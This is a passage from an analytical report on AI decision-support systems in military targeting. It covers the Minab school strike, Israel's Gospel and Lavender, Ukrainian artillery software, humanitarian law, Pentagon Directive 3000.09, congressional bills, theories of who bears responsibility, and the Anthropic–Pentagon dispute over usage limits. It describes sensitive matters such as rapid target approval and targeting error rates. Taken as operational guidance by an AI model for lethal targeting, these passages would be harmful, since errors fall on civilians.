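In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Centcom would lead a formal investigation. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon has not published the investigators' findings, so the public knows them only through Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who say flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI contributed.

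The Straits Times reported in October that top officials wanted to delay releasing the report on the Iran school strike until at least after the 3 November elections (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). For months, officials had described the inquiry as almost complete, but the Pentagon said it was still under way. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release.

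United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Their finding concerns the failure to verify the target and does not establish what Maven did.

### The claim that AI saved many aircraft

On 12 May Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described a more successful use of AI to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Iranian air defences were threatening MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft. Top-secret intelligence about these threats used to take 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit or a drone's ground station because people had to process it first. A small team used AI "bots" to convert the data to a lower classification and deliver it in two or three seconds, with people on the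 loop (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*).

This would deliver warnings 400 to 900 times faster. A drone flying at 300 km/h covers 100 to 150 km in 20 to 30 minutes, so under the old process a warning could easily have arrived after the drone had flown into danger. Here the software gives the crew more time to decide. Mistakes also do less harm than in a strike, since a false warning might cause only an unnecessary detour.

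Conley said that the Air Force had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over the previous 60 days, but he gave no number. Seck notes that hostile fire had brought down two American aircraft over Iran by then, an F-15E and an A-10. To estimate how many aircraft the tool saved, analysts would need to know how often a warning changed an aircraft's route and how likely the aircraft was to be hit otherwise. Conley's description of the tool is fairly credible because he is a named official who was speaking to Congress about his own command's work, but his claim that it saved many aircraft is an inference from data that outsiders cannot check.

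### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used an AI system called Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in 2023 that Israel once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while its new system had produced 100 in one day. His comparison covers only the number of targets.

The Israeli military's Lavender system reportedly marked people as suspected militants. The main account, by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call (2024), relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, often checking only that the person was male. The officers also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

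The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts contradict each other, and the military has not published review logs that would show which is correct. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work and may not be typical.

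The officers claimed that about 10% of the people Lavender marked were errors, or about 100 in every 1,000 names. Responsible Statecraft calls this a "false positive rate", which can mislead because in statistics that term means the share of civilians whom a system wrongly marks as militants. A 10% rate in that sense would produce 100,000 wrong names from a million civilians. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 names in less than six hours, and a check of each person's sex would catch only the women among the 100 or so errors.

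### Faster artillery in Ukraine

The best-known Ukrainian example is GIS Arta, software that matches a reported target with a gun in range, much as a taxi app matches a passenger with a driver. The British press reported in 2022 that it had cut the time from finding a target to firing from about 20 minutes to one. That figure circulated with the developers' accounts and did not come from a published trial. A witness at the congressional hearing in September 2026 spoke of AI cutting times from hours to minutes, but *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) gives no measurements and does not name a system.

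A reduction from 20 minutes to one would matter against a mobile gun, which can fire and leave within a few minutes. Much of the time saved probably comes from replacing calls between observers, headquarters and batteries. But if an officer used to spend two of the 20 minutes making sure that the target was not a friendly unit, that check no longer fits into a one-minute process. The reports don't show whether the crews dropped such checks, did them earlier or had never made them.

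### Which decisions were urgent

Most of the evidence about wrong targets concerns decisions that people could have made more slowly.

| Case | What people were deciding about | What set the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First day of strikes on Iran, including Minab | Mostly fixed sites, planned ahead | The chosen date of the attack |
| Warnings to aircraft over Iran | Air defences near a flight path | The aircraft's approach to the threat |
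| Gospel | Buildings | Mainly the military's demand for targets |
| Lavender | People on a list | The list could wait, but a strike depended on finding the person |
| GIS Arta | Artillery and other battlefield targets | How soon the target could move or fire |

Minab is strong evidence that institutions can hurry decisions about fixed targets, but we can learn little from it about how people judge advice when an enemy leaves them only seconds. The aircraft warnings and the Ukrainian artillery are closer to that situation, but neither case shows how often people noticed bad advice. Conley's tool passed on information about threats and, as he described it, did not recommend a plan, and the Ukrainian figure measures only speed.

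### Human approval and proof of control

In spring 2026 Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added that AI was not making lethal decisions. The Post's account of the approval process is consistent with this official statement about who has final authority. Lawyers and commanders review targets, and a three-star officer or someone more senior usually approves them. The Post could not establish who approved the school as a target.

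On 16 September, witnesses before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, argued that an approval button does not prove human control. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Their testimony is expert opinion, not an eyewitness account of targeting at Centcom. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with similar concerns about weak governance and possibly faulty AI-assisted operations, according to Briseño's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (2026).

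Hegseth's and the witnesses' accounts may be compatible. A person may have approved the attack on the school, as Hegseth's statement implies. That person may also have lacked the information or time to discover that it was a school, which is the kind of problem the witnesses described. Records of ordinary reviews could show how often reviewers lack that information or time.

| Record | What it would help to establish | What is public |
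|---|---|---|
| Review time for each target, and which evidence the reviewer opened | Whether approval included a real check | Only claims about whole lists, and one officer's 20 seconds |
| Rejection rate, with reasons | How many errors reviewers could have caught | No figures |
| Age of the data at the time of approval | Whether a search for old entries would have caught the error | About ten years of visible changes at Minab |
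| Errors by source | Whether software proposes more wrong targets than people do | No comparison |

The rejection rate shows little about how well reviewers catch errors unless the error rate is also known. If 3% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers reject 0.5% of all proposals, they catch at most one in six of the wrong targets. But if only 0.5% of proposals are wrong, the same rejection rate could mean that they catch every error.

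Known disasters are not enough to calculate the error rate, because strikes on empty or misidentified buildings may never make the news. Investigators would have to audit a random sample of targets, including those that reviewers rejected, and record whether each first came from an analyst, an old database or a model. If they examined 300 approved targets and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, which would still allow up to ten wrong targets on a day with 1,000 strikes.

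## What law and official policy require of the person who decides

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing the conduct of war, has no rule written specifically for decision support. Its duties fall on the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks, whatever the source of their information. Governments have added policies on military AI, but most of these concern weapons, and few are internationally binding. These laws and policies state what commanders must do, but they are not evidence that commanders do it. The main duties described here were already in force when the missiles hit the school in Minab.

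### The duties before an attack

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions are the practical steps needed to follow both rules. The most important is to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Attackers must also choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

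The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules. The United States has not ratified it, but the ICRC cites proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

A proportionality judgement weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. A collateral damage estimate covers only the harm, and the law gives no formula for weighing the two. Legality also depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so a strike that kills more people than predicted is not automatically unlawful, and a reckless strike is still unlawful even if the building happened to be empty.

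The same rules apply to air defence, because the Protocol's definition of an attack includes violence used in defence. An incoming missile is an obvious military target, and debris from an interception will usually do less harm than the warhead would. The crew's hard duty is to verify what the object is, since it might be an airliner.

### What is feasible in 100 seconds

States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military ones. A crew therefore does not break the law by skipping a ten-minute check when it has only the 100 seconds that ground radar might allow. But if the crew has time to query the aircraft's transponder and compare the track with a second sensor, it must do both. If it faces ten missiles and has ten seconds for each, perhaps only the transponder query is still feasible.

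The duty also binds planners, who may have months to meet it. They could have loaded the identification codes that the Patriot battery in Kuwait lacked, or narrowed the criteria its computer used to classify a target as a missile. Planners can also close airspace to civilian flights. In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Little verification is feasible in that time, but Iran could have closed its airspace, which it left open to airliners all night.

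It is less clear whether choosing a faster system changes what is feasible. One could argue that staff with ten seconds left to decide need take only the care possible in ten seconds, whatever caused the shortage. This is hard to accept, because a headquarters could then lower its own legal standard by speeding up. The argument is more persuasive for a crew under missile attack than for planners who set their own deadline, as on the first day in Iran.

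Faster software can also raise the standard. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to compare a target with recent satellite images, while a program can flag obvious differences in five seconds. In a 100-second engagement, the check is feasible only with the program, so a commander who has the program but leaves it off needs a good reason.

The ICRC adds that relying on a single output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law. It also notes that militaries already recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

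If something goes wrong, the legal test is reasonableness. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of the school strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. The answer depends partly on what the user knew about the system. Trusting software that was right in 970 of 1,000 realistic trials may be reasonable, but trusting it to detect outdated records is harder to defend if nobody tested whether it could.

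### Directive 3000.09 and what it leaves out

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the directive as not requiring anyone to control the weapon by hand. On that reading, it can be enough for a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

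This is looser than the Pentagon's public description. In May 2026 an official told Lyngaas that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities.

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals for an urgent military need. Since the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration.

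The directive also exempts some defensive systems from senior review. A supervised system that intercepts time-critical or saturation attacks on a crewed ship or base can qualify. Some of the systems that leave people the least time to decide therefore get lighter review, perhaps because such systems have existed for decades and mostly shoot at objects rather than people.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the Pentagon's directive works partly by defining levels of autonomy for weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore read it as excluding decision support. They blame this omission on the false assumption that advice preserves human judgement because a person still gives the order.

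The directive's boundary can produce odd results. If a missile battery's own computer suggests which of two tracks to engage first, the directive applies, because the computer is part of a weapon. On Rosen and Anderson-Samways's reading, it does not apply if a separate planning program makes the same suggestion on a tablet, even though the officer has the same ten seconds to consider it.

They propose extending the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, readable records of the software's reasoning, and a legal review of the software. The review rule would have been sensible for the fixed sites on the first day in Iran, but a crew facing ten gliders could not follow it. It would need an exception for last-minute defence, and someone would have to stop planners from using that exception for ordinary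 strikes.

### The case that existing rules are enough

The opposing view is that decision support needs no separate rule because the law already covers it. Commanders must limit civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use, and military lawyers advise them. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that operators and their superiors, not the software, are accountable for using it lawfully. Lists of protected sites and the rules of engagement apply to a target regardless of who or what suggested it. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which cover more than weapons, also call for appropriate judgement. A special rule might do harm if staff argued about whether a program counted as AI instead of checking the target.

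This establishes who must decide lawfully, but not whether the software was fit to rely on. Colleagues know from experience which intelligence officer tends to exaggerate, but they may know much less about a model that changed last week. General targeting law does not specify how many tests such a model must pass, or who must tell the commander if it doesn't check the age of its data. A commander could therefore be fully responsible in a formal sense but have no good way to meet that responsibility.

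An extension of the directive would be most useful if it focused on these gaps. It could require testing, record-keeping and disclosure of known limits, and leave decisions about individual targets to the law that already governs them.

### Speed as official policy

By contrast, the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 emphasizes speed. Basumallik and colleagues report that in it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy calls for the military to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. One of its projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to executing strikes.

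A strategy cannot suspend the law of war. Faster adoption affects how much anyone knows about the software, though it need not speed up the decision about any particular target. The 2026 defence act requires a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models to be in place by June 2027, and assessments of its major systems to be complete by January 2028. A model that entered service in December 2026 could therefore support staff decisions for a year before anyone had assessed it by that method. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year. A specialised tool for 400 missile-defence operators would not count, and it is unclear what standard would apply to it.

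ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a memo Hegseth signed on 28 September, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Lawyers should review such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The memo does not change the rules for operating them. Weighing delay is reasonable, since soldiers without working defences can die while waiting for an approval. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer but too short for software whose behaviour depends on its training data.

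On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum requires a review every year. It makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that passage concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties, not the choice of targets abroad. It also rescinds President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

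Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense (2026) that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". But the extent of that continuity depends largely on the new directive, which the Pentagon does not appear to have published. In a letter about the revision, Senator Gallego (2026) asks about targeting recommendations from decision support systems as well as autonomous weapons. The published order to revise the directive does not require the Pentagon to cover these recommendations.

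### The defence bills in December 2026

Congress may settle part of this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, which was still unfinished in early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, which goes furthest, would require human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses would be particularly valuable because they could show how often crews catch a bad recommendation before anyone is hurt.

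The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would sort every autonomous weapon or AI capability, with some exemptions, by the level of human judgement it needs. The wording looks broad enough to include decision support, but some of the safeguards work poorly for advice. For example, an off switch can stop a weapon in flight but can't undo an officer's belief in a recommendation.

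The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. It covers "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones and would require procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force, Basumallik and colleagues report.

Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), would require a designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements involving the systems it covers. That commander would be accountable however much AI had contributed to recommending the target. Because one commander could be designated for a whole class of engagements, the accountable person in missile defence could be whoever wrote the rules for a salvo. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes the covered systems as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI, so the bill might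 again exclude stand-alone planning software.

None of these proposals is law. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate never took up its own, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026). If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Reed, whose text the Senate committee largely adopted, would then be in line to chair that committee when work resumes.

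### The Red Cross, Britain and China

The ICRC's recommendations are the most specific to decision support. Users should be able to understand and challenge an output, check it against another source and disregard it. They need training in the system's limits and enough time to deliberate. The ICRC also quotes its earlier position paper, which suggested that such systems may need to work "at human speed" rather than speed decisions up to the point where people cannot intervene.

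These are recommendations, although ignoring them could lead a commander to break a binding duty. It is realistic to require deliberation at human speed for most planned strikes, but in a large missile attack people can deliberate only beforehand, when they write the rules for firing, or afterwards. The ICRC also notes that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that testing cannot anticipate, and that some can keep updating during use. A crew might therefore rehearse with one version of the software and fight with another. Schiff's bill would require a new review after significant changes, which would help if officials defined "significant" strictly.

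British policy is broader than Directive 3000.09. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy and its more detailed 2024 instructions (JSP 936) apply to AI across defence, including decision tools, so they avoid the odd boundary between the battery's computer and the tablet. They call for clear human responsibility and defined means of human control throughout a system's life, and for senior officers in each part of defence to oversee responsible use. But for weapons that identify and attack targets, Britain also relies on a phrase that is open to interpretation, "context-appropriate human involvement", and it sets no minimum time for a decision.

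China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for weapon systems to remain under human control and urges major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It is a diplomatic statement, mostly about weapons, and does not set out a review procedure for targeting software. Neither it nor the US Directive 3000.09 can show how Chinese or American commanders use such software.

### What the UN and REAIM talks have produced

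The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. It affirmed that international law, including international humanitarian law, applies at every stage of an AI system's life. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, but the humanitarian law this one refers to was already binding. The UN's longer-running talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, so a treaty reached there might not cover software that only gives advice.

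Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, is a series of summits whose scope includes decision support. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the next document, in Seoul in 2024, and neither signed the declaration at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed that declaration, which affirmed human responsibility and called for clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Like the earlier documents, it does not bind the countries that signed it.

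### Nuclear weapons

Governments' firmest promises to keep humans in control concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Britain has promised human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. These are political commitments, which a later leader could abandon. The Senate committee's draft would go further by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

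Even that ban would allow AI to give much of the advice. The Arms Control Association notes that it does not cover the use of AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would restrict. A president might therefore personally make the final decision in a few minutes, based on options and warnings that software had prepared.

### Duties before, during and after an engagement

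The table sorts the main duties by when people have to perform them.

| When | Duty | Main source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Legal review | Additional Protocol; US weapons policy | Binding on the Protocol's parties for new weapons and methods; disputed for advisory software |
| Before | Testing | Directive 3000.09; 2026 defence act | Pentagon policy for weapons; US law for major AI systems, with assessments due by January 2028 |
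| Before | Training | Geneva Conventions; ICRC | Binding for the law of war; recommended for the software's limits |
| Before | Limits on targets, places and times of use | IHL precautions; commanders' orders | Precautions are binding, but there is no standard list of limits |
| During | Verify the target, weigh civilian harm, stop if the target is wrong | IHL | Binding |
| During | Check the output against another source | ICRC | Recommended, and probably required where feasible |
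| After | Keep records of data and reasons | Senate draft; HALO Act | Proposed for AI-supported targeting |
| After | Investigate | Geneva Conventions; Pentagon policy | Binding for suspected grave breaches; policy for other civilian harm |

Most of the duties that could improve a 100-second decision have to be carried out before it. Logging is among the least developed requirements, even though it takes none of the crew's time if the software does it automatically. Without a log, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an officer ignored a warning or never received one.

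All of these duties need staff. The Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm in 2022 and a standing instruction in 2023, and Congress required a permanent centre for civilian protection. Later cuts to Centcom's civilian-harm staff removed people who could have helped commanders there meet their obligations under the law of war, but did not change those obligations. The Pentagon's inspector general, who reviewed the programme in May 2026, can recommend rebuilding it but cannot order the department to hire anyone.

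Testing has a similar problem. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to establish that AI systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the administration's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

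## How responsibility is divided among designers, commanders and institutions

When a commander acts on bad advice from software, responsibility can take at least five forms, and each may fall on a different party.

| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | Who can bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | What a person knew, could have found out and could have done | Anyone who contributed through carelessness or worse |
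| Criminal guilt | A crime, usually with intent, knowledge or recklessness | Mainly individuals |
| Civil liability | A legal duty, harm, and a court willing to hear the claim | Companies and sometimes governments |
| State responsibility | A breach of international law by the state's forces | The state |
| Duty to prevent harm | The power to reduce a future risk | Whoever has that power now |

The US Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 deserve little blame because they followed their rules of engagement, but the US Army could have reduced the risk by loading the missing identification codes.

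### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which go on learning during use can create a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Put together, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
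2. The designers and users of a learning machine cannot fully foresee or control what it does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. A learning machine can therefore cause a death for which nobody is responsible.

Sparrow argues that killing in war is permissible only if someone can answer for the deaths, and concludes that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons.

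The usual reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. A company that sends out 100 lorries with worn brakes does not know which one will crash. Similarly, a commander whose software was wrong in 30 of 1,000 realistic trials knows that some recommendations will be wrong, but not which ones. On this view, the people who choose the system, put it into service and rely on it remain responsible for what it does. Marcus Schulzke defended a version of this view in 2013 and divided responsibility for autonomous weapons among developers and the military and civilian leaders who decide how to use them.

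The reply is less convincing when nobody was careless. If engineers tested a system well and it failed in a way no test could have revealed, the people who used it took a reasonable risk, which is much less serious than a wrongful killing. Someone who doubts that there is a responsibility gap can say that this is an accident, as when a well-made shell falls short. Sparrow could answer that a shell does not select its target. Whether there is a gap then depends on whether a machine's choice of target is more like a malfunction or a decision.

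### How far the argument applies to advice

A person can reject a decision support system's output, so Matthias's argument that nobody controls what happens does not hold for these systems. Some of the software is also too simple for the argument to apply. The weapon-target assignment formula does not learn, and an engineer can work out in advance what it will recommend for any set of inputs. Matthias had in mind something closer to a model that keeps updating during use.

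The point about foresight applies better here. An officer may have full power to refuse a plan but no way to discover that it rests on an old database entry. Drawing on Holland Michel's study, the ICRC raises the concern that a user may be willing but unable to engage with the output. It also accepts that the way these systems work may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

If an intelligence officer wrongly tells a commander that a building is a barracks, the commander can ask how he knows, and an officer who was careless takes part of the blame. Software cannot take blame, so when it gives the same wrong advice, either the people who built it, tested it or supplied its data take the adviser's share, or the commander takes all of it.

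One way to judge an approval is by whether the officer could have found a reason to refuse in the time available. An officer who had a minute to read the date of the last satellite image on the screen made a real decision. If the officer had ten seconds and would have had to call another agency to find the date, the approval added almost nothing, and the people who set up the process are mainly responsible. An inquiry will find somebody's name beside the approval in either case, so when the system only advises, blaming the wrong person is probably a bigger danger than having nobody to blame.

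### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, uses "moral crumple zone" for situations where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, for which many accounts blamed the operators. A valve was stuck open, but a light on their panel suggested that it had closed. The light indicated only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

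The air-defence inquiries don't fit this pattern well. The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew of the Vincennes, the RAF's board did not scapegoat the Patriot crew, and the Gettysburg's investigators did not blame the captain alone. Armed forces have reasons to protect their crews, so in some of these cases the greater risk was that nobody would be held responsible for the deaths.

Commercial software may change this, because a supplier's sales depend on its reputation. After Minab, unnamed officials pointed to staff who relied too much on Maven, and Palantir defended its software. Blaming the staff may be fair, but it is also what a moral crumple zone would look like from outside. (Operators sometimes deserve the blame, of course. Someone who skips a check that he had time for cannot excuse himself by pointing at the software.)

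### Commanders

Commanders are directly responsible for their own orders, including a rule that allows others to fire. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates if they had effective control over those subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to do what was reasonably possible to prevent or punish them.

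How much commanders must know to be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes has long been disputed. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although the evidence that he knew about them was contested. The first Additional Protocol covers superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not ratified, covers military commanders who "should have known", arguably including some who never asked what their subordinates were doing.

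The doctrine of command responsibility suits software badly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which a program cannot do. An officer who honestly believes a false identification usually doesn't commit a crime either, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

What a commander knew can matter even when no war crime has occurred. Suppose a log shows that officers approve targets in five seconds on average and that three of the last 50 strikes relied on outdated entries. If the commander reads the log and changes nothing, he would struggle to argue that the next such mistake was unforeseeable. An American court-martial could consider a charge of dereliction of duty, for which neglect can be enough. A commander who has no log is harder to charge, which gives commanders a bad incentive to prefer systems that don't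 keep one.

### Designers

Designers control the training data, the objective and the defaults, which are the settings that apply if the user changes nothing. Defaults matter most when time is short, because a hurried user rarely changes them. A designer who puts the date of an image two clicks away may affect more strikes than any single commander does. However, designers often don't know how customers will use their product. An army may give a tool built for a 20-minute planning session to a crew that has 100 seconds.

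Criminal guilt is remote for designers, since prosecutors would normally have to prove that they knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Civil liability looks more promising, but American law restricts it heavily. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine co-pilot, survived the crash of his helicopter off Virginia and then drowned inside it. His father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three things are true:

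- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not

The majority reasoned that the government should decide the trade-offs in military design, and that contractors who could be sued would add the cost of lawsuits to their prices. But American service members generally cannot sue their own government for injuries in service, so if the contractor is protected too, nobody pays damages.

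A planning program could meet these conditions if the Pentagon had specified how to rank plans. A commercial language model probably fits them less well, because the company makes most of the training choices and the government approves few of them. The condition about warnings covers only dangers that the supplier knew about, which is awkward because a company that never tested its software on old data has nothing to disclose.

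People outside the American forces face a further obstacle when they sue. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and several companies involved in building Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against. The court applied this to the companies as well, even though the victims were airline passengers. A serious defect in targeting software might therefore never come before an American jury.

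### Institutions

Besides designers and officers, putting software to work involves integrators, who fit AI systems into existing organisations and explain developers and users to each other. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue in *Integrators at War* that because few people notice this work, failures tend to be recorded as "design faults" or "user error". Their subject is the decision to go to war, but the point also applies to the unconnected databases reportedly behind the Minab error. The person who approved the target could not have linked them, and Palantir may not have known that they were separate.

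Müller and colleagues give a historical example from 1942, when Japanese naval staff repeatedly used the same codeword for a location and so helped American codebreakers work out that the next target was Midway. They blame poor integration, because better-trained users would have varied the codewords. They add that users eventually discover that a code is broken when the enemy acts on a message, whereas nobody can prove that advice to strike first was wrong, because nobody knows what the enemy would have done. Blame after the event is therefore a weak safeguard, and checks beforehand matter more.

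Armed forces and ministries are well placed to make those checks. They can require suppliers by contract to display the age of the data, disclose the value weights and keep logs. Testers can find patterns that no single user would see. If 1% of recommendations rest on outdated records, an officer who approves ten targets a week will meet about one such error every ten weeks and may well miss it. An institution with 500 such officers will have about 50 a week to study and use in training. If an institution pre-authorises a type of engagement, the people who wrote the rule should normally bear more responsibility than the crew that applied it, because they had time to deliberate and the crew had only seconds.

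Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders and no guilty individual has been identified. In principle, this fills much of the gap in responsibility. But an honest mistake made after taking every feasible precaution may not be a breach, in which case the state has no legal duty to make reparation. Enforcement is also slow and depends on politics. In 1996, more than seven years after the Vincennes shootdown, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

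### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier that feels responsible for how customers use its software may try to limit that use, as Anthropic did when it supplied Claude to the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the largely undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

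In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said that the exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose and that it would not let vendors dictate operational uses, according to the summary in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic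 Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes, so the company had to fight two cases.

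#### Two courts, two results

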